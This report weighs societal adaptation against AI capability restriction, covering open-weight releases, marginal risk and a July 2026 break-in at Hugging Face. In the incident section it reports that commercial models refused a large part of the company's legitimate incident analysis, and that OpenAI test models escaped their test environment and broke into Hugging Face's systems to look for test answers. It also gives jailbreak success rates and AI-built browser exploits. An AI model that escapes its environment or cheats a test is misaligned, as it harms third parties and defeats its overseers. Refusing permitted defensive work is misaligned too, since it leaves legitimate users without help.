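# Whether societal adaptation complements or substitutes for restricting AI capabilities

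## What do restriction and adaptation mean, and what is in dispute?

Societies can reduce the harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Developers and governments can use *capability restriction*, or restriction for short, which is any measure that changes which AI capabilities developers build, or who can use them and how. Everyone else can use *societal adaptation*, or adaptation, to prepare for the systems that spread anyway. Adaptation reduces the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, without changing the capability or its spread. Examples include securing computers better and planning how to restart a damaged power grid.

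Climate policy has the same division. Governments cut emissions to slow warming, and they build flood defences to limit the damage from the warming that still happens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws this comparison and cites an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. According to the paper, work on the risks of the most advanced AI systems has gone mostly into restriction, which it calls "capability-modifying interventions".

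The dispute is over whether a society that spends heavily on defences can safely loosen its limits on AI, or whether the defences work only while the limits hold. Economists call two measures *substitutes* when more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and *complements* when more of one raises it. People in the debate use both words frequently, but often mean something else by them.

### From a model to a harm in five steps

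Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its bad effects into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails tailored to a particular victim.

A company develops a general-purpose model that can write very convincing emails. The model diffuses, meaning it spreads from its developer to many users, including a cybercriminal. The criminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die.

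Restriction acts just before development and just before diffusion. At the development step, the company could choose not to build the ability. It could also train the model to refuse suspicious requests, make it harder to *jailbreak* (to get past its refusals with a clever prompt), or make its writing recognisable as machine-made. At the diffusion step, the company could release the model in stages, starting with a few users. Or it could keep the model on its own computers and let customers reach it only through an online interface, known as an API, which lets the company filter requests and cut off customers who break the rules.

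Once the criminal has the model, reducing the harm depends on adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the misuse harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can hide the names and contact details of its staff, and the state can make prosecution a credible threat. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive. The firm trains its employees, installs software that flags suspect messages, and lets only a handful of people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a successful break-in. The firm may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can also make it less tempting for the firm's engineers to work for the foreign buyer, because stolen papers are often of little use without the know-how of the people who wrote them.

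Bernardi's plain-language essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives a more ordinary version, in which the emails are used for a financial scam. There the defence is a better spam filter and the remedy is insurance or compensation. Remedy is far easier in this version because an insurer can replace stolen money, while nobody can take back a weapon design.

A measure's category depends on where on the chain it acts, so some classifications sound odd at first. A prison sentence for phishing is a restriction in everyday speech, but here it counts as adaptation because it changes neither the model nor its spread. It also counts as avoidance, although punishment follows the crime, because fear of punishment deters criminals beforehand. Staged release is a restriction, yet Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. The scheme fits less well when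 the danger comes from the AI system itself. In an example about humans losing control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues list efforts to make AI systems act as people wish under "defence". Those efforts change the systems, so by their own definition they look more like restriction.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adding adaptation because restrictions are hard to enforce and also block beneficial uses. Small teams can remove safeguards cheaply, thieves can steal models, and falling training costs keep increasing the number of developers that a government would have to watch. Removing a model's knowledge of virology would stop it from helping medical students as well as bioterrorists. Restriction can still be useful. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argued that some kinds of misuse warrant targeted restrictions, and automated spear phishing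 was one of their three cases. Anderljung is an author of both papers.

*Resilience* is a society's capacity to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define a resilient society as one that can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition, more useful here, that includes resisting, absorbing and recovering from shocks. It describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

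### Open weights, the frontier, and who gains from a capability

Much of the argument concerns one form of diffusion, the release of open-weight models. A language model's *weights* are the many numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to what a user types. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

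A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot reverse the release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. After release, the developer can no longer enforce its filters or ban abusers. The only protections it keeps are those built into the weights, and users can undo much of that protection by *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on a fairly small set of examples. Tse and colleagues rate filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the more durable protections, since users cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Users can still give the model the missing material, however. Any remaining risks have to be handled through adaptation, which is why the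 two approaches conflict over open weights.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, so this year's frontier model will be an ordinary one before long. A limit on frontier models therefore always applies to a few rich developers. But a limit fixed at an absolute level of capability covers more developers each year, including smaller ones, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that it might eventually reach private citizens.

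Whether wide access is dangerous depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both sides have it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) recounts how programs that write spam and programs that detect it have developed against each other for decades. Email inboxes remain usable, but other threats may favour the defender less. Even when the balance favours defence in theory, it does little for a firm that lacks the money or staff to put the defence in place.

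People also argue about *marginal risk*, the risk that a model's release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If criminals can already download a model that writes good phishing emails, one more such model adds almost no risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but the result depends on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, some compare themselves with their competitors' models, and the total risk can rise unnoticed as the baseline rises with it. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before leave it 63% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues also worry about this accumulation, but they still use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, with the most for open models that surpass the best closed ones and little for models well below them.

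### Three different questions

People who ask whether adaptation complements or substitutes for restriction may be asking any of three things.

One question, a technical one, is whether defences change how much a restriction helps. The answer depends on how attacks, filters and access controls work, not on how anyone feels about it.

Another question is behavioural, namely whether investing in one approach weakens the effort people put into the other. People who feel better protected may take more risks (*risk compensation*). A developer may take greater risks when others bear part of the harm (*moral hazard*). A legislature that has just funded a cyberdefence programme may feel that it has dealt with AI.

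The question of justification is whether good defences make looser limits acceptable. The answer depends partly on technical facts and partly on judgements about what open access is worth and who has to live with the remaining harm.

The answers can differ, as an example with invented numbers for the phishing case shows. Suppose a model leads to 1,000 break-ins a year if anyone can download it, and 200 if the developer keeps it behind an interface and bans abusers. Now suppose firms install defences that stop nine in ten attacks.

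| | Break-ins with open access | Break-ins with restricted access | Break-ins that restriction prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Strong defences | 100 | 20 | 80 |

On the technical question the two measures are substitutes, because restriction prevents 800 break-ins without the defences and only 80 with them. The table doesn't show how the developer would respond to the defences, which is the behavioural question. The developer might lay off the team that looks for abusers because fewer victims complain, or the law might require it to keep the team at full strength. What ought to happen depends also on how much people value the benefits of open access. If they value those benefits as much as avoiding 300 break-ins, the restriction was worth having before the defences came but is not worth having afterwards. If they value them only as much as avoiding 50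 break-ins, the restriction should stay in both cases, even though the two measures are substitutes.

The measures can also be complements. If the firms need six months' warning to build their defences, and only a delayed release gives them that time, restriction raises the value of investing in defence. The finished defences might still be a good reason to open the model in the seventh month.

Separating these questions helps explain how both sides can cite the same paper. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to restriction, meaning roughly that society should do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in the same everyday sense, treating resilience as another layer of protection behind technical safeguards. In the economist's sense, such layers are often substitutes, because each leaves less for the next to catch, as in the table, though this is not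 a reason to drop either one. But Bernardi and colleagues also argue that adaptation can enable open release. They write that the main ways to avoid unacceptable harm from open models without adaptation involve restricting openness, and that adaptation gives society a better chance of enjoying the benefits of openness with fewer downsides. Supporters of open weights can fairly quote that passage, while opponents can cite the paper's statement of adverse impacts. There, Bernardi and colleagues say their main fear is that readers will take their work as a call to care less about restriction, and they add that adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky decisions.

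These passages are consistent, because defences can reduce the need for a limit without eliminating it, and people can overestimate how much defences have improved. Bernardi and colleagues leave open how much adaptation would be enough to justify releasing a given model, and most of the practical disagreement is about that question.

### The main positions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended that view in a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They oppose relying mainly on *nonproliferation*, a policy of preventing dangerous AI capabilities from reaching more actors, though they grant that a short delay can help defenders prepare. NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), signed by technology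 companies including Microsoft and Meta, concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, but maintains that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, also rejects nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She would instead make the most of the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

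Others want evidence of safety before release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that someone can manage the risks, and want openness paired with investment in public readiness. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, replied to the industry letter within days. He opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. Tse and colleagues make the threshold for release depend on how resilient the receiving society is at the time, so the same model can fall on either side of it.

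Some people in the industry focus on an earlier stage, the development of AI itself. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

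## Why do supporters of open models say defences should come first?

Supporters of open models argue both that good defences make restricting powerful models largely unnecessary and that restriction fails or does damage however good the defences are. Only the first argument makes adaptation a substitute for restriction. The second applies equally to a country with no defences, where dropping restrictions would leave nothing in their place.

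In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to change how organisations work. Their 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that picture for jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They acknowledge that slow adoption is no reason to worry less about misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. Their case on misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on what society does to improve it.

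### Why good defences might be enough

A model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A criminal preparing phishing emails might ask for a summary of someone's public profile and then for a persuasive message, and each request looks like ordinary marketing work. The criminal then combines the results into an attack using software the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training a model to refuse will either block a lot of legitimate work or miss determined attackers. They still see such training as useful because it slows down casual abusers, but they place the main defences where attacks arrive, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff who know what to look for.

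This is a better argument against relying on refusals than against keeping models closed. A company that hosts its model can also look at an account's history and ask customers to prove who they are. Those checks supply some of the missing context, and the company loses them when it releases the weights.

These defences work wherever the threat comes from. A mail filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote it. The main precedent in the 2026 essay is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedy was better software security rather than rationed access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, hardened browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning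 to biology, where suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material whether or not the customer used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call most such measures "no regret" policies, meaning that they would help even if the two authors are wrong about where AI is heading. They don't say this about open releases. Releasing models openly, and making AI widely available for defence, would build resilience if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. The case for openness therefore depends on a forecast of how AI will develop, even in the essay that supporters of open models are most likely to cite.

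Supporters also argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has built language models into the software it uses to look for flaws in open-source programs. If developers trained models to be useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while well-funded attackers could train models of their own. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more computing hardware. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, since a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation without it.

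A defender has to close every serious hole and an attacker needs only one, so numbers alone don't settle this. Saxe himself says the outcome depends on who adopts the new capabilities, how, and how fast. His one piece of evidence is that AI has been able to help deceive people for several years and attackers haven't revolutionised their operations with it. He also argues that attackers will avoid closed models because the companies running them watch for abuse and block it. That argument supports one kind of restriction, which Saxe accepts. He wants advanced hacking ability to be widely available in closed models with monitoring, alongside more open releases.

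### Why restriction might fail or do harm

Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, access to the model. Nuclear weapons have a physical chokepoint in enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan observe that enforcement has still taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no equivalent physical chokepoint for AI. The main techniques are public, and rival states can match the best models within months. If a thief leaked a model's weights, or someone discovered a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on restricting access would have no other protection.

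To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a limit on release keeps a capability from nine in ten would-be attackers, and five independent defences each stop half of the attacks that reach them. The limit alone lets through 10% of attacks, the defences alone about 3%, and both together about 0.3%. If someone then leaks the model, the limit no longer stops anybody, and the share of attacks that get through rises from 10% to 100% in a society that had only the limit, but from 0.3% to 3% in one that also had the defences.

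The leak is a very good reason to build defences, but it justifies dropping the limit beforehand only if having a limit makes people neglect the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, and write that nonproliferation directs attention away from more robust protections, but they offer no measurements to support this claim about behaviour. The sum also overstates the protection by treating the defences as independent. If all five depend on a hospital installing updates promptly, a hospital that is a year behind may have none of them.

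Having only a few advanced models could also create risks. When many services run on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees get the deep access that some safety research needs.

Another objection is about fairness. Limits on release fall on companies that build tools and on the people who would have used them well, while the harm comes from someone else. In the 2026 essay this is one of three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

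- The government acts on harm that it anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated it. The intervention is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists, such as investing in resilience.
- The government limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- The government bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

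Kapoor and Narayanan say an intervention doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but each one raises the standard of justification. A law requiring safety tests before release would go through the normal process, but it would have the other two marks because it acts on anticipated harm and puts the burden on developers. An emergency order banning open-weight models would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want extraordinary measures where they would stop, whether at restricting open-weight models, licensing every release, or controlling where researchers may travel. If those people set no limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow as models improve and to return with the next powerful digital technology.

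The fairness argument is weaker than it looks, because defences also burden those who did not build the models. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the costs fall on schools, hospitals, power companies and small businesses, or on the taxpayers who help them. Whether that is better depends on the size of each burden and who can bear it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the investment in resilience, though significant, is a far lighter burden than enforcing strict nonproliferation, but they give no figures for either.

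They also accept some restriction. They place voluntary testing before release low on their scale, and say that if done well it could tip the balance towards defenders by giving them time to prepare. They call export controls on advanced chips a modest measure, though a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They argue that a delay of a few months is worth little unless people use it to build defences, and admit that the US government is badly organised for that job. In the latest statement of this view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the same order of priorities. They expect very capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central, within a broad set of defences that includes making the models themselves safer. They grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

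The claims that restrictions are futile and that they harm defenders can both be true only if law-abiding users obey the restrictions while criminals get around them, since a limit that stops nobody can't deprive defenders of a capability. That is plausible for a ban that applies to companies in one country when anyone can download the model from another. It is much less plausible when a developer never releases the weights and chooses its customers, because criminals then have to find another model while approved defenders keep the best one.

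### Encryption and automated bug-finding

Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with two earlier technologies that governments or security experts might have tried to keep scarce. One is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government tried to restrict it by controlling exports of encryption software, proposing a compulsory back door that would let it read private communications, and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

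The encryption example shows that a government can badly misjudge the benefits of a technology it fears. It is less useful as a guide to AI models skilled at hacking, because encryption mostly protects its users. Criminals can use it to hide, but not to break into a hospital's computers.

Automated bug-finding tools are a closer match. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it fail, and a *symbolic execution engine* works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program into a dangerous state. Kapoor and Narayanan call such tools "superhuman" because for years they have searched for flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but defenders gained more because the security industry funded much of the development and because people who own a system can examine it more deeply than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan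 ask why language models would require extraordinary measures when society absorbed these tools without them.

They acknowledge that the balance between attack and defence was "completely upset" for a time on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action to improve security would plausibly have reduced the damage. They expect AI to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly defended today.

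The newest AI models can also do more than a fuzzer. A fuzzer finds where a program breaks, and for most of fuzzing's history a skilled person then had to turn that flaw into a working attack. AI models can now do much of that work too. The precedent therefore shows that defenders can benefit from freely available tools that find flaws, but it is weaker evidence that they would benefit from tools that also exploit them.

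### Marginal risk in 2024 and since

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for judging open releases. Governments and advisory bodies took up its central idea, marginal risk, when comparing open models with closed ones. An analyst first describes a specific threat, then estimates how much of that harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm and asks how easily society could defend against the added harm. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

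Most research on misuse at the time had skipped some of these steps, and the 2024 paper found that research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In one of the paper's two worked examples, automated detection of software flaws, the added risk was low and defenders could use AI too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, open models added considerable risk and good defences were hard to find. The method was therefore never a general argument for openness. Because two of its six steps are about defences, its result for a release can change as defences or models change.

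The models have changed a great deal for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model Z.AI released in August 2026, can build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.AI, so they have an interest in the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues also say that defenders can benefit from it.

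The step about ease of defence also looks different when repairs are slow to reach users. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and users stay exposed until they receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay in the Firefox web browser. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Defenders had already found and repaired the flaws, which is the advantage that Saxe and others count on, but users without the update were still vulnerable. The remedy is a faster update process, so the result doesn't refute the case for adaptation, but it does mean that giving defenders the tools is not enough if their procedures stay slow.

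The 2024 finding of low marginal risk for software flaws is therefore out of date. It is less clear whether the added capability has led to much more harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes in support of open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic held back in April because of its hacking skill, had been released with open weights. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which people named "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

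He points out that an attack usually needs several things to go right. In the Firefox case, someone still has to get the victim to visit the malicious page. A wave of disclosures is also ambiguous evidence, because defenders working harder and with better tools would produce one too. Counts of break-ins and their costs would be more informative than counts of flaws, but Lambert relies mostly on the absence of visible catastrophe.

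### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Most of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, is about economics. In an August 2026 version, the list of signatories had grown to about 270 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. These benefits would count against restriction even if they did nothing for security.

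The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban because they think defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want safeguards tied to demonstrated harms, which amounts to rejecting the precautionary approach that Kapoor and Narayanan count as the first mark of extraordinary intervention.

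In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei concedes more than many people expected from the head of a company that sells closed models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, as some officials were reportedly considering, would be useless because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out attacks.

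His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, which it could do without releasing them to anyone. To prevent this, he wants controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He regards chips as the kind of physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks, at least for building models beyond the American frontier. The positions are closer than they sound, because Kapoor and Narayanan are talking about keeping a capability from becoming widely available once somebody has built it.

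His second concern is misuse, where he disagrees with the signatories. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he worries most about biology, where building a defence could take years longer than building a weapon. He says they claim that broad access *necessarily* favours defenders, but their claim is weaker. They say defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more from the same release.

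Amodei wants his proposed mandatory tests to settle the matter. Tests can measure what a model can do and how easily people can remove its safeguards, but not how quickly hospitals install updates, which also affects the offence-defence balance. He also doesn't say in the reply what should happen when an open model fails. If the developer had to keep the weights private, the rule would prohibit that release, although Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category. In practice, he and the signatories therefore disagree about who has to produce evidence first. Amodei would require it from the developer before release, while the signatories would wait until someone can demonstrate harm.

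A company could sign the letter and still believe that wide access carries risks. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited time in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Such a window is useful only if wide availability brings new danger and is delayed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

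An incident two weeks before the letter gave its supporters their best example of a defender who needed an open model. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. Its staff then turned to leading commercial models for help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions.

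That didn't work, because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone committing one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem of missing context, which in this case blocked a defender. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The work took hours instead of the days the company would usually expect. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a longer account from 27 July, also names GLM-5.2 as the model used to investigate. Drawing on that account, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the closed models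 were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused a large part of the work, though evidently not all of it.

Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had attacked it, and considered both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attackers were instead its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, whose hacking skills it had been testing with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, which supports the signatories' point that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. The attack also shows how much depends on controls during development, before a model is considered for release.

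The incident is good but narrow evidence that defenders need open models. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and it benefited from one that it could run privately. A closed provider can meet the first need by approving defenders in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them. OpenAI has such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Private use is harder to arrange with a closed model because the provider would have to install it on the customer's machines. A ban on American companies using Chinese open models would have stopped Hugging Face, which is based in New York, from using GLM-5.2, but would not have affected the attacker.

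The incident does not show that defenders need open models as capable as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 could read and organise the records of an attack by more advanced systems, which is easier than inventing the attack. Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does might require a stronger model. The incident also doesn't show how much open models help attackers, since the attackers used none. And Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which a school or a small hospital would not have.

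Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. Defenders who want approval from a closed provider also need to get it in advance, because a company has little time during a break-in to prove that it is the victim.

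## Why do others say defences only work alongside restriction?

People who favour restriction mostly agree that society needs better defences, but they worry that defences alone will fail, either because some attacks are too destructive to absorb or because a capability can spread faster than anyone can prepare for it. They propose different policies. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability where other measures fall short and the restriction can be precise. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling chips, model weights and access. Toner thinks such controls can't hold for long, and would use short delays to get defences built.

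### Restriction where other measures fall short

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which leaves out accidents. They divide it into a "misuse chain" of three stages: an attacker acquires the means, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A government or company can step in at any stage, by changing who has the means, limiting the harm, or dealing with its aftermath. Rules about the aftermath can also encourage prevention. For example, a US law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in catching fraud.

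The first stage covers more than AI. Making a chemical weapon requires ingredients as well as a formula, so Anderljung and Hazell count controls on the sale of ingredients as capability restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues' definition would instead class these controls as adaptation to AI.

Almost any measure against misuse also obstructs some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff* and assess it by multiplying two ratios:

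- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

One sentence of their paper defines targetedness as the inverse of this ratio, but in the formula and the examples a higher ratio is better. If the product is above 1, the harm avoided is worth more than the use lost, ignoring the cost of running the restriction.

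The result is sensitive to the filter's error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has 10,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.1. A filter catches 60% of misuses and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate uses. Half the harm from the misuses it catches happens anyway, because the attackers find another tool, while the blocked users lose the whole benefit. Targetedness is then 30 × 0.5, or 15. Multiplying this by the value ratio gives 1.5, which is above 1, so the filter is worth having. If it wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate uses instead, the product would be 0.6, and the filter would not be worth having.

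Real filters can easily make errors on that scale. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an image filter might reject any request containing "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

Defences affect the sum through the value ratio. If firms halve the harm that each misuse does, the product in the first case falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the filter is no longer worth having. By this method, then, restriction and adaptation are often substitutes. Anderljung and Hazell in fact generally prefer to act late in the chain, where people have more of the context that a developer lacks. They think restriction is most likely to be justified under three conditions:

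- Measures at the later stages are not effective enough.
- The potential harm is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms.
- Someone can restrict the capability without blocking much legitimate use.

They treat these as considerations that strengthen a case and don't set a pass mark for any of them.

One of their examples is a program called MegaSyn, which designs candidate drugs. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Later measures look weak here, because an attacker could release a poison almost anywhere and punishment would come after people had died. The harm could be severe even if drug discovery does far more good overall. The developer could restrict such a program fairly precisely by keeping it behind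 an online interface, withholding molecules above a certain toxicity, making exceptions for approved researchers working on antidotes, and keeping a log for the police.

The example meets all three conditions, but it also shows that a restriction may achieve little. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and it ran on an old laptop, so a competent group could build its own. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but reply that having fewer capable attackers is still better. That is reasonable if most of the danger comes from people who couldn't build the program themselves, but much less so if it comes from trained chemists. Anderljung and Hazell also think that physical controls, such as screening orders placed with chemical suppliers, probably matter more than anything done to the AI, so they expect much of the protection to come from adaptation even in a case that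 favours restriction.

Restriction can also make the later stages more effective. A company that hosts a model can keep records of what it produced or mark its output invisibly, and police and online platforms can then trace a user or recognise a fake. Records and investigations are complements in the economist's sense, because each may be of little use without the other. Record-keeping and marking are also well targeted, because they barely affect ordinary users. But a developer that releases a model openly gives up most of these measures.

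### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues argue from national security that rival states can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Terrorists have no such projects to sabotage and are much harder to deter. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, argues that they should therefore be denied the means of attack. He distinguishes this from trying to keep chips away from powerful rival countries, which he thinks is worth considering but is not the paper's focus.

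*Superintelligence Strategy* models its nonproliferation policy on the handling of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has three parts.

*Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them, much as governments track enriched uranium. States would keep records of who owns each chip, inspect data centres and check that owners destroy obsolete chips. Some chips could report their location after an update to their built-in software, without an expensive redesign.

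*Information security* protects model weights and the research behind them from theft. Hendrycks would focus on keeping out terrorists and dishonest employees, because protecting against a superpower's spies is far harder and, he thinks, less crucial. He and his colleagues also want an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

The remaining part, *AI security*, covers safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, verify the identity of customers who need sensitive capabilities, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because best practice changes every year. They would presume developers partly responsible for catastrophic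 misuse of their models and leave developers to work out how to prevent it.

They don't expect any of these measures to work every time, and rely on each to catch some of what the others miss. As evidence that safeguards can be robust, they cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through. But several of the measures work only on hosted models, so the plan depends on the ban on releasing expert-level virology models.

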